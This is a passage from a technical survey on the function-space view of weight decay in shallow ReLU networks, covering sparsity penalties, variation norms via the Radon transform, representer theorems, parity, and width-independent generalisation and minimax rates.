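Penalised biases favour merging only slightly, and they do not always give the sparsest function. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a stronger alternative, which raises each neuron's strength to a power p between 0 and 1:

Σ_j (|a_j||w_j|)^p

At p = 1, this penalty is equivalent to weight decay with free biases. As p approaches zero, each active neuron contributes nearly 1 regardless of its strength, so the sum approaches the number of active neurons. In the four-point example with p = 0.5, the function that joins the dots has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and the function with a single knot has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The single-knot penalty is now about 30 percent lower, regardless of where the data lie.

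Nakhleh and Nowak studied networks with one input, free biases and a free linear term. They proved that for every p below 1, the interpolant with the lowest penalty has at most n − 2 knots. It also has the lowest total slope change, so it is one of the functions Hanin described. It is unique for all but finitely many values of p, apart from ties caused by symmetries in the data. When p is below a threshold that depends on the data, no interpolant has fewer knots. If the data bend the same way at no more than two neighbouring points in a row, this holds for every p below 1.

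This is because powers below 1 are concave, so the penalty is lower at the extremes. Suppose we add a fifth point, (4, 6), to the example, so that the slopes between the points are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The function can now start with slope 0, pass through (2, 1) with some slope u between 1 and 2, and end with slope 3. Its two slope changes are u and 3 − u. They sum to 3 for every u, so weight decay with free biases penalises all these functions equally. With p = 0.5, the penalty √u + √(3 − u) is about 2.45 in the middle, at u = 1.5, and about 2.41 at either end. The tie between the two ends is one of those caused by symmetry. The lowest penalty is always at a corner of the set of possible slopes. There are finitely many corners, and at least one is a sparsest interpolant.

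With several inputs, a small enough p also gives a sparsest network, but the penalty applies to each input weight and bias separately. A sparsest network therefore has the fewest nonzero weights and biases going into its active neurons, but not necessarily the fewest neurons.

The drawback is that the problem is no longer convex, even at infinite width, so the equivalences in the earlier sections do not apply. Nakhleh and Nowak also know of no efficient way to find how small p has to be. Their proof could be used to estimate the threshold, but only by checking exponentially many corners.

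Experiments on two synthetic datasets compared penalties with powers p = 0.4, 0.7 and 1 against ordinary Adam training and AdamW weight decay. Networks trained with any of the three powers became much sparser, and much earlier. On the dataset with one input, p = 0.4 found the sparsest solution. p = 1 also beat AdamW by a wide margin, even though it has the same best functions as weight decay with free biases. At least part of the improvement therefore probably came from the training algorithm, which handled the penalty directly, rather than from the smaller power.

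### Exact solutions for classification

In classification the targets are labels, +1 or −1, and the network's output only has to be at least 1 where the label is +1 and at most −1 where it is −1. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found all the minimum-norm solutions to this problem for one input in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*. They assume that the label switches at least three times from left to right. When biases are penalised, they also assume that the first two groups of equal labels lie to the left of zero and the last two to the right.

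With free biases, the optimal functions equal exactly +1 and −1 at the two points on either side of each switch. All their knots lie within the groups between switches, where the function bends downwards if the label is +1 and upwards if it is −1. With penalised biases, the solution is unique and has exactly one knot in each of these groups, the fewest possible. The proof of uniqueness confirms a conjecture by Boursier and Flammarion.

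For example, suppose the label is +1 at −2, −1 at −1, +1 at 1, 2 and 3, and −1 at 4. Every optimal function rises to 1 at x = 1 with slope 1 and falls from 1 at x = 3 with slope −2. In between, it can stay flat at 1, with knots at 1 and 3, or keep rising to a single knot at 7/3 and then fall. The slope changes by a total of 3 either way. Penalising the biases favours the function with the peak, because the penalty is about 7.62 for the single knot and 7.74 for the two knots.

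Unlike in regression, adding a free linear term does not change the optimal functions here. It does make the global minimum easier to reach, as discussed in the later section on training. With three or more switches, the function has to bend both ways and cross zero several times. Drabik and colleagues use this to build any straight line the function needs from its existing knots, just by choosing the side of its knot on which each neuron is active.

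They also studied training with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, and a small amount of weight decay. With squared error and free biases, weight decay does not narrow down which interpolant of the adjusted targets is learned. With the logistic loss it does, because the loss keeps falling as a prediction moves further to the correct side. If two knots in the same group have a training point between them, the network can raise the function at that point, or lower it if the label is −1, without increasing the norm. At the optimum, all the knots in a group must therefore lie between the same two neighbouring training inputs.

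In the example, this rules out the flat function, because x = 2 lies between its knots. If we rescale the function so that its smallest margin is 1, the prediction at x = 2 is always 2 in the limit as λ goes to zero. Most minimum-norm solutions with free biases are therefore never the limit of training with ever weaker weight decay, even if training always finds the global minimum.

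## What function is learned from several inputs?

With one input, each neuron bends the function at a point. With d inputs, the neuron a max(0, w·x + b) bends it along the hyperplane where w·x + b = 0, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The neuron is zero on one side of the hyperplane and has a constant slope on the other, so it adds a straight fold that runs across the whole input space. Crossing the fold at a right angle changes the slope by |a|‖w‖, the neuron's strength.

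In this section, the biases and the linear term are free unless stated otherwise. Under these assumptions, the variation norm is the sum of all the fold strengths if no two neurons share a fold.

The norm has to add up the slope changes across hyperplanes in every direction, because the slope changes along a single line do not give this sum. A line in the unit direction u usually crosses the fold at an angle, and the slope along it then changes by only |a||w·u|. For example, |x₁| + |x₂| has two folds, each of strength 2, so its norm is 4. Its total slope change is 2 along either axis and at most about 2.83 along any line, which it reaches along the diagonal.

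### Separating the folds

A smooth function has infinitely many folds, each infinitely weak, and folds in every direction pass through each point. To calculate its norm, we have to work out how much of the bending at each point belongs to each direction. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, solved this problem with the Radon transform, which replaces a function by its integrals over hyperplanes:

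Rf(w, b) = the integral of f over the hyperplane w·x = b, where ‖w‖ = 1

CT scanners use the same transform. The scanner measures the total density along many lines through a slice of the body, and its software reconstructs the slice from these totals.

The link to neurons is the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives of f along each input axis. For a single neuron, it is zero everywhere except on the fold. Let α(w, b) be the density of signed strength on the fold w·x = b. Then

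Δf(x) = ∫ α(w, w·x) dw

which is the total strength of all the folds through x. Ongie and colleagues inverted this relation to find α and then integrated its absolute value. When d is odd, the result is

norm of f = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)) × ∫∫ |∂^(d+1) Rf(w, b)/∂b^(d+1)| db dw

To apply the formula, we choose a direction w, slide a hyperplane along it, and record the integral of f over the hyperplane as a function of its position b. We differentiate this record d + 1 times, take absolute values, and add up over all positions and directions. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point and the formula reduces to ∫|f″(x)| dx, the total slope change. (The factor of ½ is there because the directions 1 and −1 describe the same points.)

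The bell-shaped function exp(−‖x‖²/2) with three inputs has an integral of 2π exp(−b²/2) over any plane at distance b from the origin. Differentiating this four times with respect to b and then integrating gives a norm of about 7.0. With one input, the same function has a norm of about 2.4.

For even d, the formula needs a fractional power of the Laplacian. The integrals also do not exist for many functions, including ReLU networks, which grow without limit. Ongie and colleagues handle these cases with a more general definition that tests f against smooth functions, and they prove that the value it gives always equals the smallest total strength. They give only upper and lower bounds when there is no free linear term, and the norm can then rise by up to twice the length of the function's average gradient far from the origin.

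### Which functions have a finite norm

A function of d inputs has a finite norm if the absolute value of each of its derivatives up to order d + 1 has a finite integral. This condition becomes very demanding as d grows, since it involves derivatives up to order 4 for three inputs and up to order 102 for 101 inputs. It is sufficient but not necessary, because a single neuron has a finite norm even though its slope is undefined at its fold.

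Bump functions show how the requirement depends on the number of inputs, d. Let f be (1 − ‖x‖²)^k inside the unit ball and zero outside. Ongie and colleagues state that, for odd d ≥ 3, the norm of f is finite exactly when k is at least (d + 1)/2. When k = 2, the norm is about 46 with three inputs and infinite with five. Wojtowytsch (2022), in *Optimal Bump Functions for Shallow ReLU Networks*, found an error in their proof that the norm is infinite for smaller k. The statement still holds, because it follows from his lemma on how smooth a radially symmetric function of finite norm must be.

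Shrinking a bump to a fraction ε of its width without changing its height multiplies its norm by 1/ε, so a minimum-norm interpolant cannot consist of ever thinner spikes at the data points.

Some simple functions have an infinite norm, such as the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|). Its straight folds stop at its edges, but a neuron's fold extends forever, and cancelling only the unwanted part with other neurons would take unlimited total strength. Ongie and colleagues proved that almost every piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region has an infinite norm. They conjectured that a piecewise linear function has a finite norm only if a finite shallow network can represent it exactly. A network with two hidden layers can represent the pyramid exactly with a few neurons. The cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖) also has an infinite norm for two or more inputs, because it has a fold along a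 curved surface.

A wide shallow network can still approximate the pyramid or the cone as closely as we like on a bounded region, but the total strength it needs grows without limit as the approximation improves.

### Some best fit is always a finite network

Suppose we search over all functions of finite norm, including those that only an infinite network can represent, for the one that minimises

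training loss + λ × norm

Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, proved that at least one minimiser is a finite ReLU network plus a linear term, with at most n − (d + 1) neurons. For 100 examples with ten inputs, that is 89 neurons. This result, of a kind called a representer theorem, requires a strictly convex loss, such as squared error, and training inputs that do not all lie on one hyperplane. With one input the limit is n − 2, which matches the number of knots in the solutions of Debarre and colleagues. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore has the same minimum as the infinite problem once the width reaches n − (d + 1).

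The proof uses extreme points, which are the points of a convex set that do not lie midway between two others. The corners of a square are its extreme points. Parhi and Nowak first use the Radon transform to turn each function into a measure over hyperplanes, in which a neuron becomes a spike at a single hyperplane. The best measures form a convex set that has an extreme point.

If a best measure has mass in n + 1 separate regions, we can shift mass between them without changing any prediction, using the same linear dependence that let us delete surplus neurons. Neither a small shift nor its reverse can change the total mass, because if one raised it, the other would lower it below the minimum. The original measure then lies midway between two other best measures, so it is not an extreme point. An extreme point must therefore consist of at most n spikes. The free linear term has d + 1 adjustable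 numbers that can offset changes in the predictions, which reduces the limit to n − (d + 1).

The full proof is harder because free biases can be arbitrarily large. Since neurons could in principle move off to infinity, Parhi and Nowak had to prove that a minimiser exists. Earlier work avoided this problem by assuming a bounded set of neurons.

The theorem guarantees a solution with finitely many neurons, but there may be others, including some with infinitely many. The parabola (x − 1)² in the earlier four-point example was a solution with infinitely many neurons.

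### When every solution is finite

Functions like the parabola are no longer solutions if the penalty includes the biases. Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, proved that every minimiser is then a finite network, even when infinite ones are allowed. They treat the bias as another input weight and do not use a free linear term.

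Their main tool is the dual certificate, a function of a neuron's direction:

η(w) = Σ_i p_i max(0, w·x_i)

Here w has length 1, and the p_i are chosen so that η lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 or −1 at every neuron the solution uses. For λ above zero, p_i is the network's error on example i divided by λ, so η is the rescaled correlation from the earlier dual problem. As before, η is linear within each activation pattern, so on the sphere of directions it reaches 1 or −1 at only finitely many points.

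With free biases, only the input weights have length 1, and the bias can take any value. The possible neurons then form a cylinder instead of a sphere. A linear function can be constant along a straight line on a cylinder, so a range of biases can be optimal at once. This is how the knots in the four-point example could spread out into a parabola.

Del Grande and colleagues bound the number of neurons in any solution by 3^n, because a neuron can be on, off or exactly at zero for each example. When n is larger than d, they reduce this bound to a multiple of n^d, where d includes the constant input for the bias. Both bounds are far above n, although at least one solution needs no more than n neurons.

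They also show that the solution is unique if the certificate reaches 1 or −1 only at the solution's own neurons and those neurons have linearly independent output vectors on the training data. The earlier example with inputs −√3 and √3 fails the second condition. It has three usable neurons but only two training points, so the neurons' output vectors have two entries each and must be linearly dependent, and many mixtures are optimal.

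Del Grande and colleagues asked whether small label errors would split one neuron into several or create new ones. They assume that the solution to the noiseless interpolation problem meets these conditions, plus one more on any neuron whose fold passes through a training point. If λ and the noise are small enough, and the noise is at most a fixed multiple of λ, the solution with noisy labels has the same number of neurons. As λ goes to zero, its neurons converge to the original ones. If no fold passes through a training point, and a further independence condition holds, each neuron's direction and strength change by at most a multiple of λ.

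The example with inputs 1 and −1 and targets 2 and 1 shows this rate. The first neuron's strength is 2 − λ, and a label error of ζ changes it to 2 + ζ − λ. If |ζ| ≤ λ, the strength stays within 2λ of 2. But the theorem applies only when the noise shrinks along with λ, so it does not cover data with a fixed amount of noise.

### Ridges and bumps

A ridge function varies in only one direction, so it has the form φ(w·x) with ‖w‖ = 1. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, note that its norm is the total slope change of φ, just as with one input. A tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, with slopes of 1 and −1, therefore has a norm of 4 whether the network has one input or a thousand. More generally, Bach showed that a function of only k directions has a norm no larger than that of the same function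 with k inputs.

Minimising the norm can make the network learn a ridge function. Suppose all the training inputs lie on one straight line. A neuron at an angle to the line needs more strength than one pointing along it to produce the same slope change along the line. In every minimum-norm interpolant, all the neurons therefore point along the line, and the learned function is a ridge function plus the free linear term.

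A bump that falls off in every direction has a higher norm. Wojtowytsch looked for the function of least norm that equals 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere outside the unit ball, with no constraint in between. For odd d, he proved that exactly one radially symmetric function achieves the minimum. (He leaves open whether functions without this symmetry can tie with it.)

With three inputs, the solution, a bump, is the average of g(w·x) over all directions w, where g is a zigzag function of one variable. g falls from 1 at zero to −0.5 at ±0.5, then rises to 0 at ±1 and stays there. Its slope changes by 6 at the centre, by 4 at each low point and by 1 at each end. These changes total 16, which is also the norm of the bump. At distance r from the origin, the height of the bump equals the average of g between −r and r. It falls in a straight line from 1 at the centre to 0.25 at r = 0.5, then follows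 the curve (1 − r)²/(2r) down to zero at r = 1. Beyond that, the bump stays at zero because the negative parts of g cancel the positive part.

The least norm grows in proportion to d. Wojtowytsch gives the limiting rate as about 3.6 per input, but his construction implies about 7.1, because the classical constant he uses is defined in terms of a polynomial's degree, which is twice the n in his formula.

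A small change to the problem makes the growth exponential. If the function must equal 1 on a ball of radius ε instead of just at the origin, Wojtowytsch proves that, for large enough d, the norm is at least

ε²√d / (1 − ε²)^((d+1)/2)

For ε = 0.5, this bound rises by more than a third with every two extra inputs. Weight decay therefore makes it far easier for a shallow network to learn a sharp peak at one point than a flat plateau with the same surroundings. A network with two hidden layers avoids the exponential growth with the number of inputs.

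### Parity and the limits of the preference for few directions

Weight decay does not always find a ridge function when one fits the data, even though unused directions add nothing to the norm. Ardeshir and colleagues proved this with parity. Each input is a list of d entries, each 1 or −1, and the label is their product. We take d to be even and include all 2^d possible inputs, which are the corners of a d-dimensional cube.

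A ridge function can fit these data perfectly because the label depends only on how many entries are −1, which the sum of the entries determines. The function can zigzag between 1 and −1 as the sum increases. For d = 100, its slope changes by 20 at each of 99 bends, so its norm is 1,980. Ardeshir and colleagues proved that any ridge function within 0.5 of every label has a norm of at least d^(3/2)/(2√2), or about 354 for d = 100.

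An average of many ridge functions can fit the labels with a smaller norm than a single ridge function can. For any corner w, the corners x with w·x = 0 differ from w in exactly half their entries. These all have the same label, so one narrow tent in the direction w fits them and is zero at every other corner. For d = 100, the tent has a norm of 20. We then average the tents for all 2^100 choices of w. Each x lies under the peak of about 8 percent of the tents, so dividing the average by this fraction restores the labels. The result fits every label and has a norm of at most about 251, while a single ridge function that fits them has a norm of at least 354.

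In general, the best ridge function has a norm of order d^(3/2), while the average has a norm of order d, the lowest order possible for any function that fits parity. The average uses an enormous number of neurons, but if small errors are acceptable, a random sample of directions gives a similar norm with about d^(3/2) neurons. The zigzag needs only about d neurons. So the minimum-norm solution can use more directions and neurons than necessary, because the norm depends on the total strength of the folds, not the number of directions. Ardeshir and colleagues found the same gap for other rapidly oscillating ridge functions.

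This preference can also hurt predictions. Suppose the network sees only n random corners, all with correct labels. Other methods can learn parity exactly from order d examples. But if n is much smaller than d²/√(log d), with probability at least one half every minimum-norm interpolant has a mean squared error close to 1 or higher, no better than always predicting zero. With so few examples, a function can fit them one small group at a time with a norm too low to match parity on the rest of the cube. Order d³ examples are enough for good predictions if the outputs are clipped to between −1 and 1. The exact number needed, between these two limits, is unknown.

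### How fast interpolants approach the target as data become dense

If all inputs lie in the unit ball, a neuron whose fold is close to the edge may be nonzero only on a thin cap. It then has little effect on the function, but its norm is the same as that of a neuron with its fold through the centre. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks*, correct for this by giving neurons near the edge less weight. In the version for the ball, the neuron max(0, w·x − t) with ‖w‖ = 1 has the weight

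(1 − t)^((d+2)/4)

With ten inputs, the weight is 1 for a fold through the centre and 0.001 for a fold at t = 0.9. Penalising the biases has the opposite effect, since it penalises folds far from the origin more heavily.

A weighted variation space is the set of functions for which this weighted norm is finite. It includes functions whose ordinary norm is infinite, but DeVore and colleagues proved that networks of m neurons approximate these as fast as functions whose ordinary norm is finite, with an error of order m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). The right weights depend on the shape of the region, so they are different for a cube.

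Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, studied how closely such a network approximates a target function as it interpolates more of the function's exact values. They measured the density of the data by h, the largest distance from any point in the ball to the nearest training input. They proved that, for small h, the root-mean-square error over the ball is at most a constant times h^(3/4) times the target's weighted norm.

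A single neuron shows why the exponent cannot be larger in general. Suppose every training input is at least κh from the edge of the ball, for some fixed κ. A neuron whose fold cuts off a cap of depth κh is then zero at every training input. If we scale it to have a weighted norm of 1, its size over the ball is of order h^(3/4). When the target is this neuron, the minimum-norm interpolant is zero, so its error is also of order h^(3/4).

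With many inputs, the bound shrinks slowly as examples are added. Halving h reduces the bound by about 40 percent, but with d inputs it takes about 2^d times as many evenly spread examples. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes about 10,000 times as many examples. This is a worst-case rate for the whole weighted space, and particular targets can be much easier to learn.

Ordinary weight decay does not use these weights, but an upper bound of the same order still applies to it when the target has a finite ordinary norm, because the weight never exceeds a constant that depends only on d. Li and colleagues show that the rate also holds for interpolants that do not exactly minimise the weighted norm, as long as their weighted norm is at most a fixed multiple of the target's.

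They also proved a partial converse, that the target has a finite weighted norm if the interpolants converge to it fast enough. The proof uses dual certificates to limit how much the norm can grow from one interpolant to the next as the data become denser. It requires bounds on how many neurons the interpolants use and on how close those neurons are to being linearly dependent. The error must fall faster when there are more neurons or when they are closer to linear dependence.

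## Why does a small norm give good predictions at any width?

Training labels usually contain noise, and a network that fits the noise predicts badly on new inputs. The classical counting argument links this risk to the number of parameters. Limiting the norm also controls the risk, with guarantees that are the same for every width above a minimum. Unless stated otherwise, the norm includes the biases.

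### Fitting random signs

One way to measure how easily a class of functions fits noise is to replace the labels with coin flips. For each training input x_i we draw a sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the function in the class that matches the signs best. The Rademacher complexity is the average score of the best match over all draws:

Rad = E max_f (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i)

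*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes the complexity of a class of functions as its ability to correlate with random noise. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because the random signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs has complexity 1.

If the complexity is low, training error is close to test error for every function in the class at once. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) gives the standard inequality. If the loss on an example always lies between 0 and C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average training loss and the expected test loss of every function differ by at most

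2 Rad + C √(ln(4/δ)/n)

where Rad is the complexity of the losses.

### Where the number of neurons drops out

Scale every neuron so that its input weights have length 1, and let s_j be its signed strength. Suppose that the total strength, Σ_j |s_j|, is at most M. For one draw of the signs, the score of a single neuron with direction u is

c(u) = (1/n) Σ_i σ_i max(0, u·x_i)

The score of the whole network is the sum of s_j c(u_j), which satisfies

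Σ_j s_j c(u_j) ≤ Σ_j |s_j| |c(u_j)| ≤ M max_u |c(u)|

The number of neurons does not appear on the right-hand side because a weighted sum of neurons correlates with noise no better than its best single neuron would if it had all the strength. For example, if two neurons have strengths 3 and −1 and scores 0.02 and −0.05, the network scores 0.11. Giving all the strength to the second neuron, as −4, would raise this to 0.2.

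A small norm works at any width because weight decay limits the sum of the neurons' strengths. Suppose it limited the sum of their squares to M² instead, and m neurons all had the same score c. Each neuron could then have strength M/√m, and their combined score would be √m M c, which grows with width.

It remains to bound the best score of a single neuron. Reversing all the signs turns c(u) into −c(u) and is equally likely, so dropping the absolute value lowers the average by at most a factor of 2. Next, the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. By a standard result called the contraction lemma, a function with this property cannot raise the average best score, so we can replace max(0, u·x_i) with u·x_i. The best direction for this linear score points along the sum of the vectors σ_i x_i, and the score is the length of that sum divided by n. The sum is a random walk of n steps. If no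 input is longer than R, counting the constant entry for the bias, its average length is at most R√n. Therefore

Rad ≤ 2MR/√n

*Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2024) works through these steps with Gaussian noise in place of the signs. For R = 1, it finds that 4M²/ε² examples are enough to keep the complexity below ε, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons. The bound for deeper networks doesn't depend on width either. In the version reviewed in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the norm is a product over the layers, and for a fixed product the bound grows roughly as the square root of the depth.

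To apply the bound to squared error, suppose that the labels lie between −B and B, and clip the network's outputs to the same range. The slope of the squared error is then at most 4B, so the contraction lemma multiplies the complexity by at most 4B. The gap between training and test error is at most

16BMR/√n + 4B² √(ln(4/δ)/n)

For B = R = 1, M = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.7. A network that always predicts zero has a squared error of at most 1, so the guarantee is useless at this sample size. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 2.9 million examples. The argument explains why width need not matter, but the bound it gives is weak.

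### A faster rate

Let h(x) be the average label at input x, which is the best possible prediction under squared error. The excess risk of a learned function is its expected test error minus that of h, which equals the mean squared distance between the two functions. If h has norm at most M, then by the argument above, the excess risk of the best-fitting network is at most a multiple of M/√n.

That bound is pessimistic because it covers functions far from h, which the data would rule out. Write each label as y_i = h(x_i) + η_i, where η_i is noise, and let f be the best-fitting network. If h itself is a candidate, then f fits the labels at least as well as h does. Expanding the squares gives

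(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − h(x_i))² ≤ (2/n) Σ_i η_i (f(x_i) − h(x_i))

The left side is the squared distance between f and h on the training inputs, and the right side is twice the correlation of the noise with f − h. A small difference cannot correlate strongly with the noise. Any bound on the distance therefore tightens the bound on the correlation, which tightens the bound on the distance.

Statisticians call this technique localisation. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, applied it to shallow ReLU networks. They proved that if a function has norm at most M and root-mean-square size at most δ on the training inputs, its correlation with the noise is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

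M^(d/(d+3)) δ^(3/(d+3)) / √n

At δ = M this is the earlier M/√n, and it shrinks as δ does. Take d = 10, n = 10,000 and M = 1, and leave out the constants and logarithms. Starting from δ = 1, the correlation is at most 0.01, so the squared distance is too, and δ is at most 0.1. At δ = 0.1 the correlation is at most 0.0059, and further rounds settle at 0.0055. For M = 1, the general solution is

δ² = n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3))

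Yang and Zhou's theorem assumes that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, the labels are bounded, and h has norm at most 1. For any constant M ≥ 1, it bounds the excess risk of the best-fitting network of norm at most M, with outputs clipped to the range of the labels. With high probability, this risk is at most a constant times n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) log n. The width must be at least of order n^(d/(2d+3)) but has no upper limit.

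The minimum width depends on how well m neurons can approximate h. Their largest error is at most of order m^(−(d+3)/(2d)), and its square falls to the level of the error from noise when m reaches n^(d/(2d+3)). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is about 55 neurons, up to constants. These have 660 parameters. A network of 10,000 neurons has 120,000 parameters, or 12 for every training example, and the same guarantee. (Reaching the global minimum exactly can take up to n neurons, but here a close approximation is enough.)

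Limited width can also raise the norm that a function requires, because the representation with the smallest norm may need more neurons than the network has. Yang and Zhou proved that if m neurons can compute a function at all, they can do so with at most three times the smallest norm possible at any finite width.

The minimum width is the same as in Yang and Zhou's earlier results for networks with fewer parameters than examples. There the width itself limits overfitting, so it has to be about right, whereas a network with a limit on its norm only has to be wide enough. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* by Ma and Yang (2026) is a recent example of the earlier approach. It covers targets whose Fourier transform f̂ has a finite integral of (1 + |ξ|)^s |f̂(ξ)|, so that high frequencies are weak. Deep networks learn these at the best possible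 rate, n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)) up to logarithms, but the theorem fixes the order of the number of nonzero parameters.

### The norm limit balances bias and variance

For a general target, Yang and Zhou's bound on the excess risk has two terms. The first is the squared error of the best approximation to h with norm at most M, which is the bias. The second comes from fitting noise and is the variance:

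M^(2d/(2d+3)) n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) log(nM)

Increasing M lowers the bias but raises the variance. For d = 10, doubling M multiplies the variance term by about 1.8. Width affects only the bias, and only when the network has too few neurons.

With weight decay, λ takes the place of M. Yang and Zhou proved the same rate for global minimisers of the weight decay objective. In the form used so far, with half the sum of squared errors, λ should be of order n^(d/(2d+3)) log n. (They average the squared errors, which makes their λ smaller by a factor of order n.)

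The main difficulty in the proof is that weight decay sets no explicit limit on the norm. Comparing the learned network with the zero network bounds the learned network's norm by a multiple of n/λ, which grows with n and is too loose. Yang and Zhou instead compare the learned network with a good approximation to h. If h has norm at most 1, the learned function's norm then stays below a fixed constant with high probability.

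The theorems also cover targets whose norm may be infinite. A Hölder class of smoothness α contains functions whose values or derivatives change at a limited rate. At α = 1, for example, the functions have limited slope, and a larger α limits higher derivatives as well. If α is above (d+3)/2, all functions in the class have a variation norm below some constant, so the earlier rate applies. If α is lower, the norm limit has to grow with the sample:

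- M of order n^((d+3−2α)/(2d+4α));
- width of at least order n^(d/(d+2α));
- excess risk of order n^(−2α/(d+2α)), up to a logarithm.

The next table gives the values of these formulas for d = 10 and n = 10,000, with constants and logarithms omitted, so the values are useful mainly for comparing rows.

| Target | Norm limit M | Weight decay λ | Minimum width | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation norm at most 1 | 1 | 55 | 55 | 0.0055 |
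| Hölder, α = 4 | 3.6 | 46 | 167 | 0.017 |
| Hölder, α = 1 | 68 | 32 | 2,154 | 0.22 |

Rougher targets need weaker weight decay and more neurons, and even then they are harder to learn. Localisation also helps them proportionally less. Compared with the simpler M/√n argument, it lowers the excess risk from 0.29 to 0.22 for rougher targets with α = 1, and from 0.01 to 0.0055 for targets of norm at most 1.

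Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, extend the guarantees to any noise whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian. They penalise the sum of the absolute values of each neuron's input weights instead of the length of its weight vector, and obtain the same rate and minimum width for targets of small norm. Their theorem for smooth targets gives only an upper limit on λ. This must be a slip, because it would allow λ = 0, and a wide network with no penalty can fit the noise exactly and take almost any values elsewhere.

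### The best possible rate, and why linear methods miss it

Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that no method can do better on this class of targets, apart from constants and logarithms. They used the norm with free biases and a free linear term. For any method there is a target of norm at most C on which its expected excess risk is at least of order

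(n/σ²)^(−(d+3)/(2d+3))

where σ² is the variance of Gaussian noise. This is a minimax bound, meaning that it describes the best guarantee any method can give against the hardest target in the class. Parhi and Nowak also proved that minimising the error under a norm limit attains this rate when the width is unlimited. Yang and Zhou's contribution was to cover finite widths and Hölder classes.

As d grows, the rate slows towards n^(−1/2) but never past it, so it avoids the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The Hölder rate for α = 1 is subject to this curse. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 64 times as many examples for Hölder targets, but only 3.4 times as many for targets of small norm.

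Many standard methods do much worse on targets of small norm. A linear method computes each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Kernel methods, including networks that train only their output weights, are linear in this sense when they use squared error and a squared penalty. Training in the kernel regime, covered in the next section, behaves the same way. Training both layers with weight decay is not linear. In the earlier two-point example, each prediction was the target minus λ, or zero if that was negative.

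Parhi and Nowak proved that every linear method has an excess risk of at least order n^(−3/(d+3)) on some target in the class. The table compares the two rates and shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error.

| Inputs | Norm-limited network | Linear method, at best | More data to halve the error: network | More data to halve the error: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.75) | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
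| 10 | n^(−0.57) | n^(−0.23) | 3.4 times | 20 times |
| 100 | n^(−0.51) | n^(−0.03) | 3.9 times | 2 × 10^10 times |

The gap exists because the class contains functions that bend sharply in a few places or directions. A linear method sets how it averages the labels without using their values, so it cannot smooth less where the labels show a sharp bend. With many input variables, the bend could lie in any of a huge number of directions, and the same fixed averaging has to work for all of them. A network trained with weight decay can place its folds based on the labels.

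Parhi and Nowak illustrate this with noisy samples of a function of one input that oscillates quickly in some regions and slowly in others. When they fitted a cubic smoothing spline, which is a kernel method, a strong penalty flattened the fast oscillations and a weak one let the spline fit noise in the slow regions. A network with weight decay followed both the fast and slow oscillations. With two inputs, a spline and a network did equally well on a sum of three smooth bumps, but the spline did poorly on a triangular wave running in a random direction. These examples are only illustrations, because Parhi and Nowak tuned the penalties by hand and judged the results by eye. The results agree with the theory, which predicts that networks have an advantage for some targets in the class but not all.

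Liu and colleagues compared a norm-penalised network, trained through a convex programme, with a kernel method on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs and between 40 and 300 training examples. The network had a much lower test error. On artificial data with three inputs, where the target was a single neuron, both methods improved at the same rate, which the researchers attribute to the small number of inputs. They also found that the convex method was slow and unstable and needed an extremely accurate solver.

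For deep networks, *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) reports a larger gap. On a class of functions that deep ReLU networks compute, the minimax error falls as 1/n up to a logarithmic factor, while the error of the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks in the kernel regime, is exponentially worse.

### How much the constants matter

The rates leave out constants that depend on d. Liu and colleagues object that nobody has worked out this dependence for the rate n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). If the constants grow exponentially with d, the curse of dimensionality has only moved from the exponent into the constant. They therefore proved a slightly slower rate with an explicit factor:

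M² d² n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2))

The constants that remain do not grow with d, but the factor d² is large. For d = 10, if the other constants are equal, the bound improves on the simple n^(−1/2) rate only once n^(1/22) exceeds 100, which takes 10^44 examples. Yang and Zhou's faster rate has a similar problem. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, n^(−13/23) is only 1.8 times smaller than n^(−1/2), while the factor log n in their theorem is about 9. At realistic sample sizes, the useful guarantee is still the simple one of order M/√n. The sharper theorem matters because it matches the lower bound and so identifies the best rate for large n.

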